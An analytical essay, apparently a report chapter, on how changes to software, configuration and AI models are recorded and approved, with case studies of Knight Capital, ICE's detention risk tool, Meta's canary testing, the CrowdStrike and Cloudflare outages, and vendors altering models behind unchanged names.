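Knight's order router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the market. In July 2012 Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a yes-or-no flag on each order that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that a parent order was complete, and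 never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. One technician did not copy it to the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure for releasing code to SMARS and did not require a second technician to check the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

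From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. As the losses grew, the unwanted shares collected in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly trace the shares.

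The attempt to back out the change made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, as a back-out plan would ordinarily require. But incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Reverting one component is safe only if the components around it are still compatible with its earlier state. The insurer would have a milder version of this problem, since setting its threshold back to 0.80 would not pay anyone it had refused in the meantime.

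The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the losses. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets. A better change record alone might not have helped, because a ticket stating that the new code was on SMARS would have been accurate for only seven of the eight servers. HMRC guards against this by requiring its teams to record the current configuration as well as their changes to it.

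### Whether approval boards prevent failures

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, based on a survey of almost 1,000 people who work with software, suggests that adding another layer of approval, as companies often do after a scare like Knight's, is a mistake. DORA grouped respondents by four measures of their teams' performance: how often they released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of changes damaged the service and needed repair. Respondents whose organizations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group.

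DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that approval could cause failures, because extra approvals slow releases and changes then pile up into larger batches, which are more likely to go wrong. It recommends that a colleague review each change while it is being written, with automated tests to catch errors early. That would satisfy segregation of duties, and it is close to the check that Knight lacked.

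The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval boards than it appears. Two of the four measures concern speed, so a board that holds every significant change for a week will lower a team's score on both, even if its decisions are excellent. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so it can't establish whether the boards or the poor performance came first. DORA observes that organizations often respond to failures by adding approvals, so some of the struggling teams may have acquired boards because they were struggling.

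DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to organizations familiar with DevOps, which combines software development and operations and favors frequent small releases. The statistical link between approval processes and performance was also weaker than most others in DORA's model. It was significant at the 5% level, while most were significant at the 0.1% level.

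DORA's earlier surveys give some support to the finding on failure rates. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes *Accelerate*, a book by DORA's researchers, as reporting no correlation between outside approval and the rate of failed changes. The 2019 report, however, describes earlier research as finding that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures. This wording looks like a mistake, since it contradicts the report's own conclusion.

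The FCA's review, which drew on data about actual changes at financial firms, gives defenders of boards a reason to examine big changes closely. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* quotes the review's finding that changes caused 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents in 2019 but 24% of those that firms rated as highly severe. A second opinion on a few major changes could be worth the delay.

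It is doubtful that boards provide a real second opinion. They approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they had not rejected any. The FCA suggested that they might be acting more as "flight control", keeping changes from colliding, than as a check on quality. But a high approval rate is ambiguous, like a clerk's low override rate. Teams may fix or withdraw weak proposals because they know a board will read them. The review also supports DORA on batch size. According to Regulation Tomorrow, firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates.

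DORA still sees a role for boards in coordinating teams and in business decisions that need senior approval, such as how much risk to accept to launch sooner. Setting a fraud threshold is closer to that kind of business decision than most software changes are. The available evidence suggests that a colleague's review is at least as good as a board's for catching a missed server, but a programmer has no special authority to decide how many claimants an insurer should refuse.

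Neither body of evidence can show how well boards would make that decision, because both measure damage to the service. If the insurer's new threshold worked as intended, with no outage and no repair, DORA would count it as a successful change regardless of the 120,000 refusals.

### What the change record leaves out

When a team separates duties through peer review, DORA says the record should list the change, who made it and each approval. That record, together with the version history HMRC requires, would improve considerably on the insurer's single row. It would name the head of claims as well as the analyst, but might still omit the consultant who suggested 0.75.

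Neither DORA nor HMRC requires a count of the cases that the change will affect. The insurer could have worked this out from the scores in its decision log before approving the new threshold. An analyst could probably have counted February's claims scoring above 0.75 and no higher than 0.80 in a few minutes, and would have found about 9,000. The head of claims would then have known, when approving the 0.05 change, that it meant roughly 9,000 more refusals a month.

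The reason for the policy choice is missing too. Staff may write "reduce fraud losses" on a ticket, which explains why the insurer wanted a lower threshold but not why it chose 0.75 over 0.78 or how many honest claimants it was prepared to refuse. To learn this, an auditor who arrives in December has to find the people who chose the number, and they may not remember.

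## What edits to the US immigration detention tool did, 2012 to 2017

Change records seldom show how many people a change affected or why somebody chose one setting over another. Researchers have reconstructed much of both for one government system. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports noncitizens, uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to detain people while their deportation cases are pending. ICE edited this tool repeatedly between 2012 and 2017, and in June 2017 it removed the option of recommending release. Talbert considers that edit a stronger example of hidden rule-making than eCAT. Officers and supervisors still made every decision, but the share of people they released fell by about half.

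### What the tool took in and what it recommended

ICE first tried the tool in its Baltimore and Washington offices in July 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reports that the tool then guided decisions about 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. Reformers hoped it would reduce detention by limiting detention to people who might flee or endanger others.

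An officer first checked for a "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy or serious illness. The software then checked whether the law required detention, as it does for people with certain criminal convictions, and calculated two scores. The public safety score came mostly from criminal records. In the first version, a recent conviction for a low-severity offense added 2 points and one for intentional homicide added 7. The flight risk score came mostly from an interview. Having no stable address added 2 points, while having a lawyer or living with close relatives subtracted 1.

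The software classed each score as low, medium or high risk and looked up the combination in a grid. It could recommend release, detention with the chance of release on bond (a payment meant to ensure that the person comes to court), or detention without bond. A fourth result, "supervisor to determine", left the choice to a person.

The officer then agreed or disagreed with the recommendation, and a supervisor made the final decision. A supervisor who overrode the tool had to type an explanation, but didn't need one if the tool had left the decision open. The supervisor's screen showed the risk levels. The factors behind them were available too, but nobody had to look at them.

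Unless the law required detention, a person ICE held without bond could ask an immigration judge to reconsider, but often waited weeks for a hearing. Neither the judge nor the detained person saw the tool's assessment.

The tool was strict from the start. About a month after the national launch, it recommended release for 0.8% of people, detention with bond for 33% and detention without bond for 47%. It left about 20% to supervisors, who chose both release (10%) and detention without bond (76%) more often than the tool did.

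### Editing the tool to match its users

By February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of the recommendations, often because they wanted a harsher outcome. For example, supervisors changed "detain, eligible for bond" to detention without bond in roughly 30% of cases for people charged with or convicted of driving under the influence. Some field offices never offered bond to anyone with such a record.

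ICE changed the tool's scoring to bring its recommendations closer to the decisions supervisors were already making, instead of telling those offices to follow the tool. In a January 2014 memo to field offices about the new scoring, headquarters predicted "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations", according to Evans and Koulish.

In 2013, a person whose only offense was cocaine possession, with a conviction three years earlier, received 2 points for a low-severity offense, and anyone with 4 points or fewer was rated a low risk to public safety. In January 2014, ICE reclassified possession of drugs other than marijuana as moderate severity, worth 4 points, and lowered the limit for "low" risk from 4 points to 3. The same person was now a medium risk, and the tool would no longer recommend release. Either edit alone would have left this person in the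 low category, so an investigator who assessed the edits one at a time would have found no effect.

Evans and Koulish found no evidence that ICE made these edits because people it had rated low-risk later committed crimes. The edits followed supervisors' decisions, whether or not those decisions had been right.

Not every edit was harsher. The January 2014 version treated petty theft more leniently and gave more weight to family ties. The grid also changed in both directions, as this table shows for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain:

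| Public safety risk | Flight risk | 2012–2013 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | No bond |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | No bond |
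| High | Low | Bond | Bond | No bond |
| High | Medium | Bond | No bond | No bond |
| High | High | Bond | No bond | No bond |

The February 2015 edit removed bond from the tool's recommendations. It also rewrote the flight risk score to match the enforcement priorities President Obama announced the previous November. Entering the country without authorization after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and 9 points were enough for a high-risk rating. Having a lawyer or a work permit no longer counted.

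Evans and Koulish object that a recent arrival isn't necessarily likely to flee. The agency may have had good reasons to give these cases priority, but the software still labeled the result "flight risk". A supervisor who looked only at the summary could not have known that the label now depended largely on a date of entry.

### Whether the edits reduced dissent

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analyzed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 successive versions of the tool. They conclude that officials edited it largely to reduce "dissent", their term for officers' and supervisors' objections to its recommendations.

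Under version 2.3, which ICE was using around the 2012 presidential election, officers dissented in 32.6% of the cases that the tool rated a low security risk and 17.8% of those it rated high. Under version 6.3, in use before the 2016 election, dissent fell to 20.3% in low-risk cases and only 1.7% in high-risk cases.

Koulish and Calvo treat the difference between the two groups as a sign of how punitive officers were. They statistically divide this difference into a part explained by case characteristics and a remainder, which they attribute to officers' bias. The remainder grew from 4.7 percentage points under version 2.3 to 9.9 under version 6.3. But it would also include the effects of any relevant facts missing from their data, so it is an uncertain measure of officers' attitudes.

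The comparison also treats dissent in a high-risk case as leniency, though it often may not have been. The tool's early versions recommended detention with bond for many high-risk people, and an officer could dissent because bond seemed too generous. By 2015 the tool recommended no bond for all of them, so harsh officers had nothing to object to. That probably explains much of the fall to 1.7%.

Factors other than edits also influenced dissent. In the year after the 2012 election, officers' overall dissent rate fell from 30% to a little over 15% while version 2.3 remained in use. Under version 6.3, it rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. The union representing ICE officers endorsed Donald Trump on 26 September 2016. Dissent in low-risk cases, which averaged 26% in the surrounding weeks, reached 43.5% the next day and 53.1% the day after. The people ICE processed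 that week are unlikely to have been dangerous enough to explain the increase.

An edit can also lower the dissent rate without changing anyone's mind. In 2013, a supervisor who detained the person with the cocaine conviction might have had to override a release recommendation and explain why. In 2014, the tool no longer recommended release, so the same decision required no override. ICE would hold the same person for the same unstated reason, but its records would contain one fewer disagreement.

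### The edit of 5 June 2017

On 5 June 2017, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release to anyone. It also changed the flight risk scoring and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Afterwards the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) estimated how much these edits changed the decisions that officers and supervisors made.

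A replay would show which recommendations changed but not how officers would have responded to the new ones. Hausman instead used regression discontinuity in time, which estimates the effect of a change that begins on a known date. The researcher fits one trend to the outcomes before that date and another to those after it, then measures the gap between the two trends at that date. People whom ICE processed just before and just after 5 June should have been much alike, so a sudden drop in releases suggests that something that day caused it. A gradual drop would show up in the trends instead.

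Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. If that difference had lasted for a year with 350,000 decisions, ICE would have held about 17,500 more people. The study design cannot show whether it lasted, because it measures the drop only at the date of the edit.

Officers' habits help explain why changing a recommendation mattered so much. Before the edit, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterwards, they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, even though the tool was recommending detention for many more people. Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's recommendation.

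In one study that Hausman cites, judges in criminal bail cases overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. He suggests that ICE officers may follow their tool more closely because they answer to supervisors, while judges are independent.

Hausman acknowledges that his data did not include nationality, race or other demographic details, so he could not tell whether the edit affected some groups more than others. He also acknowledges that he could not separate the effect of the new flight risk scoring from that of the new recommendations. The fall of about five percentage points is therefore an estimate for the edit as a whole. In principle, it would also include the effect of any separate order to officers that took effect on the same day.

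An earlier shift among officers against release can't easily explain the further drop in the release rate on the day of the June edit. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) found that officers in the New York area began departing from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, soon after Trump took office, and describes the June edit as making an existing practice official. That is plausible, but a change that began in February would already have lowered the release rate by early June.

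### How the edits came to light

Outsiders needed years to learn how the tool worked. In the fall of 2014, Evans, Koulish and three colleagues filed five requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, replied that it had no records describing how the tool assessed risk. The researchers sued in federal court in Minnesota, and a law firm represented them for free. They signed a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before Trump's inauguration.

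They eventually received more than 1,700 pages, along with the scoring rules, the history of changes to those rules and summary results for 1.4 million assessments. They had also asked for the evidence behind the choice of risk factors and their weights, but the government produced none.

In what looks like a plain mistake, the software's rules treated violating a protection order (a court order to stay away from someone, for example) as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had not included it among those grounds. Evans and Koulish think the software may have recommended detention without bond for thousands of people as a result. Like the errors in Colorado's Medicaid rules, this mistake could affect every matching case, but lawyers for the people affected had no access to the rules and could not challenge it.

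These records did not cover the June 2017 edit, so Evans and Koulish relied on Reuters, which reported in June 2018 that the tool no longer recommended release.

The New York Civil Liberties Union used its own information request to obtain data on ICE's decisions in the New York area. In early 2020 it represented the plaintiffs in Velesaca, a lawsuit against ICE. The Intercept (2020) reported that the suit accused ICE of using the algorithm as a rubber stamp, violating the constitutional right to due process and immigration law, which calls for "individualized determinations". An ICE spokesperson declined to comment.

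*Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), which the case put on the public record, analyzes 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York office. Hausman was then a doctoral student and had been a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union until the previous summer. He inferred the dates of two edits from the recommendations logged in each case. The tool last recommended bond on 13 February 2015 and last recommended release on 5 June 2017, apart from three entries on a single day in 2019 that he considered errors.

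His figures for New York's final decisions are worth seeing year by year:

| Year | Decisions | Bond set | Released | Held without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,159 | 1,112 | 960 | 60% |
| 2014 | 3,920 | 559 | 1,025 | 60% |
| 2015 | 1,926 | 45 | 116 | 92% |
| 2016 | 1,524 | 1 | 84 | 94% |
| 2017 | 2,969 | 4 | 71 | 97% |
| 2018 | 3,288 | 1 | 45 | 99% |
| 2019, to 30 September | 1,647 | 1 | 35 | 98% |

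The biggest jump in detention in this table came in 2015, the year the tool stopped recommending bond, although the declaration emphasizes the rise after 2017. Supervisors could still set bond, but the number of times they did so fell from 559 in 2014 to 45 in 2015 and one in 2016.

The edit may not have caused all of that jump. The number of cases also halved in 2015, possibly because the new enforcement priorities changed whom ICE arrested, and the people it still arrested may have had more serious records. But a different mix of people seems unlikely to have made bond disappear almost completely.

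The 2017 edit mattered more for people whom the tool rated low on both risks, because they were the only ones it had still been recommending for release. New York held 58% of them without bond in 2016, 85% in 2017 and 97% in 2018. Unlike Hausman's later study, these yearly figures cannot isolate the effect of the edit, and the share had already risen from 35% in 2014 to 58% in 2016.

### Who decided

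ICE's records name an officer and a supervisor for each detention. Hausman's estimates suggest that these names are nearly as incomplete a record of who decided as the invented insurer's log, which credits every refusal to "System".

Just after the edit, ICE held roughly 95 of every 100 people whose cases it decided. It would have held about 90 of them under the old version too. It held the other five or so because it had changed the tool, but nobody can identify their files, because they carry the same signatures as the rest. There is a strong case that whoever ordered the edit decided those five cases. The supervisors share responsibility, because they had the authority to release each person and didn't use it.

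The supervisors' share looks larger among New York's lowest-risk cases. In 2018 the tool recommended detention for 19 of these 163 people and left the other 144 to a supervisor. The office held 158 of the 163 without bond, including at least 139 of the 144 left to a supervisor. In 2014, when the tool still recommended release for most people in this group, the same office released more than half of them. The edit left supervisors free to release these people, but they no longer had to override a release recommendation and explain why in order to detain them.

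It is also hard to tell who was behind the edits. Emails sent on behalf of Marc Rapp, ICE's assistant director for law enforcement systems and analysis, informed field offices of the changes in January 2014 and February 2015, but they don't show who devised the new scoring. The 2015 version followed the president's priorities, while the 2014 version drew on the overrides of supervisors around the country, who influenced the scoring without being asked to draft it. Hausman attributes the June 2017 decision to ICE but doesn't identify who wrote or approved the change.

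Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, distinguish between officials who undermined the tool "from the top", by editing it, and officers who did so "from the bottom", by disregarding it. In 2014 these two forms of undermining combined when headquarters built the stricter supervisors' habits into the recommendations for every office, including those that had been more willing to release people.

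The June 2017 edit also changed which supervisors had to explain their decisions. The tool required a written reason only from supervisors who disagreed with its current version, though written reasons are one of the few things that would let a reviewer tell a considered judgment from a habit. Before the edit, supervisors had to explain detaining someone against a release recommendation. The edit removed release recommendations, and after that, the supervisors who had to give reasons were mainly those who wanted to release someone. Enforcing the requirement more strictly would have improved the files, but it might also have made the edit more effective by giving supervisors another reason to agree with the tool.

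## Configuration changes become continuous and partly automatic, 2014 to 2025

ICE went through 19 versions of its detention tool in about four years, few enough for researchers to study individual edits. Over the same period, Facebook changed its site's configuration thousands of times a day. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes Configerator, the system the company's engineers built to manage these changes. No committee can consider each change at that pace, so software took over much of the testing and some of the editing.

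### Inside Configerator

Facebook used configuration to choose which users saw a new feature, run experiments, move traffic between data centers and install updated machine-learning models. Engineers usually wrote a short program that generated the settings. Configerator kept both the program and its output in version control, and a second program watched for new entries and sent them out. A change that had passed its tests took about 15 seconds to reach hundreds of thousands of servers.

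At Facebook, a configuration change had to pass up to four checks before full deployment. Software verified that the new values obeyed rules set by engineers, and a colleague reviewed the edit as if it were code. If the change affected the website or apps, Facebook also tested it in an isolated copy of the system. Finally, the company tested the change in stages on live servers.

Software made about 89% of the changes to raw configuration files, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management*, a summary of the paper. People or tools write raw files directly instead of generating them from source code, and these files made up only about a quarter of the total. Across all types of configuration, the automated share was 39%, according to a later part of the series, *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*. Many of the automated changes were probably routine operations,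 such as shifting traffic from one region to another, that don't change how Facebook treats anyone, so the thousands of changes a day are not a count of meta-decisions.

Most edits were also small, with about half changing one or two lines and 8.7% changing more than 100. But an edit's length is a poor guide to its importance, since the insurer's move from 0.80 to 0.75 would take one line. In 2016 a Facebook developer mistakenly changed a phone app's limit on fetched comments from 25 to 0, and users saw no comments. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company quickly corrected the number on its servers, but most phones took more than a day to receive the correction.

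The pace has since risen. An engineer at Meta, formerly Facebook, wrote in @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* that the company makes several sets of configuration changes a second at peak. In *Configurations* (2026), a Meta podcast, the engineer Joe Romano put the volume at thousands or tens of thousands an hour, from people and automation together. Developers of Meta's phone apps change configuration about 15 times as often as code, according to Guo and colleagues. For some settings, such as how much data an app should fetch in advance, a person decides what to optimize and a program picks the value to suit the phone's battery and network.

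### How a canary lets a change through

Engineers call the staged test a canary, after the birds miners took underground to warn them of gas. A few machines get the new setting while the others keep the old one, and software compares the two groups on chosen measures of health. If the first group does worse by more than an agreed margin, the software stops the change. Otherwise it sends it to more machines.

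In Tang and colleagues' example, a change went to 20 servers and then to a cluster of thousands. One condition for passing was that the click-through rate, the share of people who click on what they see, not fall by more than a set percentage. The whole test took about ten minutes.

At first, engineers had to work out for themselves which services a change might break. Meta later built AutoCanary, which looks up the services that read a setting, runs each enrolled service's test and blocks the change if any test fails. More tests meant more false alarms. In a hypothetical example from @Scale, a safe change has an 86% chance of passing three tests but only a 23% chance of passing six. Dropping the least reliable test raises the chance to 76%.

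Meta therefore built another program to find unreliable tests. It repeatedly runs each test on a setting that no service reads and that therefore cannot break anything. AutoCanary skips any test that fails too often. Engineers set the acceptable pass rate, but software selects which tests to run on each change. Since Meta introduced the program, its engineers have seen one large incident that a skipped test might have caught.

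People sometimes ignore canary test results. Continuous Delivery 2.0 recounts a case from the 2015 paper in which an engineer overrode a failed canary test and caused crashes. Romano said that developers still attribute failures to noise and retry, so Meta has added software that compares the attempts and prompts them to stop.

Canaries for phone apps are larger. Meta tries a change on 0.5% of users for 30 minutes, then on half of all users for four hours. In one month it ran 81,014 canaries and caught 15 bugs, about one per 5,400 canaries. The two bugs that Guo and colleagues describe in detail both crashed an app. The count of 15 doesn't show how many harmful changes got through, because a canary detects only the kinds of harm someone has chosen to measure.

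If the insurer tested its new fraud threshold on the same schedule, applying it to 0.5% of claims for 30 minutes would cover about three claims. Applying it to half of claims for four hours would cover roughly 2,300, including 27 that the insurer would have paid under the old threshold. The insurer's servers would run normally throughout, so a canary test that checked for crashes and delays would pass the change.

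The insurer could add the refusal rate to the canary's measures, which would give the canary a fair chance of detecting the increase. But the analyst lowered the threshold in order to refuse more claims, so somebody would still have to decide how large an increase was acceptable. A rate also shows only the net effect. If a new scoring model refused 27 honest claimants and paid 27 dishonest ones whom the old model had caught, the refusal rate would stay the same. The insurer would still need a replay to find the claims whose outcomes had changed.

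### Five likes for an angry face

Facebook's ranking of posts shows how setting a few numbers can be a choice about values. In 2016 the company let users respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as well as "like". From 2017 its ranking software counted each of the new reactions as five likes, as Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. An employee had asked on an internal message board whether this would favor controversial posts over agreeable ones.

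In early 2018 Facebook overhauled the ranking to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the points it assigned:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points according to how the people involved were connected. Before that multiplication, a post with 100 likes would earn 100 points, and a post with ten angry reactions and three significant comments would earn 140. If angry reactions earned no points, the second post would earn 90 and fall below the first.

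The company had some evidence for its numbers. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful, according to the television station KVIA. Turning their answers into a ranking still required deciding what the feed was for.

By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and poor-quality news. The company eventually cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero, while "love" and "sad" reactions kept a higher weight, according to Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* reports that the cut had no effect on engagement. A canary test that measured engagement would probably have passed either an increase or a decrease in the weight, although the change altered what people saw.

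The headline about anger was somewhat unfair. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained that the *Washington Post* had focused on one emoji when the weight applied to all five. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts. Both points are good reasons to doubt that Facebook set out to spread anger, but they don't show that the effect was small, because angry reactions may have been rare overall but common on the posts that worried the data scientists.

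Facebook kept some internal records of these changes, but outsiders had to guess at them. Gizmodo's index of the leaked documents lists internal posts on planned changes to the ranking measure in 2020 and a launch note about reducing the influence of angry reactions. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook in the fall of 2018 to say that the most divisive material was going viral, and that he blamed the overhaul. The public learned the weights from leaked documents in 2021, more than three years after the overhaul.

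### The CrowdStrike update that was "not code"

A canary release is much better at catching crashes than value choices, but it can catch them only in changes that go through it. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, and in 2024 it sent customers two types of update. One type, called Sensor Content, included code and machine-learning models. CrowdStrike tested this content manually and automatically, installed it on its own computers, then released it to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

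The other type, Rapid Response Content, described suspicious behavior for the software to look for. CrowdStrike ran it through an automated checker but did not release it in stages or let customers delay it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) classes it as configuration data and adds: "It is not code or a kernel driver." (A kernel driver is a program with access to the core of the operating system.)

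At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update of this second type. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then the update had crashed millions of Windows devices, as The Hacker News (2024) reported.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a template introduced in February, which had 21 fields although the code that used it supplied only 20 values. Early updates accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never needed the missing value. One of the July updates required a specific value there. The software tried to read it from beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The automated checker had approved the update because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

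Staged release would very likely have limited the damage, because the first machines to receive the update would have crashed and CrowdStrike could have stopped there. It would not have removed the mismatch, which had survived several rounds of testing. The company concluded that it should release every such update in stages, and it gave customers control over when to install them. It had a serious reason to hurry, since attackers keep changing their methods and a customer without the latest update may miss new attacks. That argues for a short test, such as Facebook's, which took ten minutes.

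### Cloudflare's bot scores, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and helps them keep out bots. A machine-learning model gives every request a bot score, and websites can write rules that use the score to block requests. A "feature file" lists the traits the model uses. A program rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to Cloudflare's entire network so that the model can keep up with new bots.

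Cloudflare's (2025) account of the outage begins with a change to database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which let users see details of more tables. The program that builds the feature file queried the database for a list of columns without specifying which set of tables to use, so it now received duplicates. The file grew from its usual 60 or so features to more than 200, the limit that Cloudflare's traffic software could load.

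Cloudflare was running two versions of that software. The newer one failed, and website visitors saw error pages. The older one kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots by score would have turned away many real visitors. Anyone who monitored only the number of error pages would have missed these refusals. As with the lenders that received wrong scores from Equifax, a site's own log would have been accurate but would not have shown the cause.

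Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually, which is normally the careful approach, but here it made the fault harder to find. Only files built on updated parts of the database were bad, so the network kept failing and recovering, and staff at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

Cloudflare had rolled out the permission change in stages, but the change altered a file that went to its whole network within minutes, apparently because the company trusted files generated by its own software. Cloudflare has since said it will check such files as strictly as it checks user input.

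### Who authored a change that no one intended

At Cloudflare, one engineer or team changed the permissions, others had written the query and set the limit of 200, and a program built the faulty file and sent it out. Nobody decided to give every visitor a score of zero. A thorough change record might name an author for each human contribution, but not for the file. CrowdStrike's update did have an author, who meant to detect an attack technique, and the update could not have crashed anything without the mismatch left over from February.

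Both companies had decided in advance to let this whole class of changes reach every machine without a staged test, much like approving a "standard" change. That decision determined how far a later mistake would spread. An investigator would probably learn more from the record of it than from the name on the last edit, but neither company said in its account who had made the decision.

Leaving out names can be deliberate. Romano said that Meta's incident reviews "blame the systems, not the people", and engineers who don't fear punishment are probably more candid about what went wrong. Such reviews help prevent further failures but are less useful for finding out who is answerable.

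Meta makes so many changes that finding the one responsible for a problem takes some investigation. A bad change often produces a spike in the health measures during its canary test, even if it passes. Staff compare the time and place of those spikes with the tests that were running, and Romano said this usually narrows the thousands of changes made each hour to a handful. The method detects only harm that shows up in the measures, so it would not find a change that led an insurer to refuse different people at the same overall rate.

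Meta is also considering a faster route for automated changes. Its engineer Ishwari Aghav described their risk as more predictable than that of changes people write. She may be right about most of them, but Cloudflare's feature file was also an automated change, and it was routine until someone changed a database's permissions.

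## Vendors change models that other organizations rely on, 2023 to 2026

An organization that rents a model usually can't search for the change behind a problem as Meta's engineers can, because the vendor makes the changes and keeps the records. Suppose the invented insurer drops its fraud score and sends each claim file to a vendor's language model, which returns "pay" or "refuse". The insurer's software reaches the model through an API, a connection that lets one company's programs send requests to another's servers. Every request includes the model's name, which the insurer can store in its decision log, but the vendor can change the system behind that name without changing the name itself.

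### How a model changes behind its name

Some model names are aliases, which the vendor can point at a newer version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced chat-latest, an alias for the newest model in ChatGPT, on 28 May 2026 and updated it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. An insurer that used it to decide claims, against OpenAI's advice to use other models for production work, would have gone through four versions in a little over four months. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what vendors disclose, counts ten releases in nineteen months under the alias deepseek-chat, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

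Other names refer to a snapshot, a single version that the vendor promises not to change but can eventually retire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialized variants, and it may give as little as two weeks for previews. It can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires faster action. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice on its retirement page. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both, so an insurer that has changed nothing since 2025 must soon move its claims to a much newer model.

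Requests to a retired model normally fail, and somebody notices, but the change is harder to spot when the vendor redirects those requests to another model. According to *AI Model Tracker*, a third-party list, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026 and pointed its name at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A customer's log would then show the old name next to decisions that the new model made.

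The software around a model can also change, including the program that routes requests to servers, the filters that block unsafe content, any hidden instructions, and the code that runs the model. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in the way GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, three days after releasing them. The model names didn't change, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. If an insurer was sending these models photographs of damaged cars, the same photograph could have led to a payment before the fix and a refusal after it, or the reverse.

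The company that hosts a model can also affect its output. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. *The name is not the model* describes a test in which the same model behaved differently depending on the route a request took. On one route, about a tenth of refusals cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the testers' prompt. The testers could not tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer had supplied it.

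### What a dated snapshot fixes

In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to update the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the configuration of an existing model ID, which identifies an exact version. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which picks each word from the probabilities the model produces. Changes to these occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior", and Anthropic tells customers to suspect them first when a stable model starts behaving oddly.

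Customers can't always tell a snapshot from an alias by name. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in its IDs with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic's *Models overview* said in 2025 that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, and recommended using exact versions in production. OpenAI lists dated names for GPT-5.5 and several earlier models, but only undated ones for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

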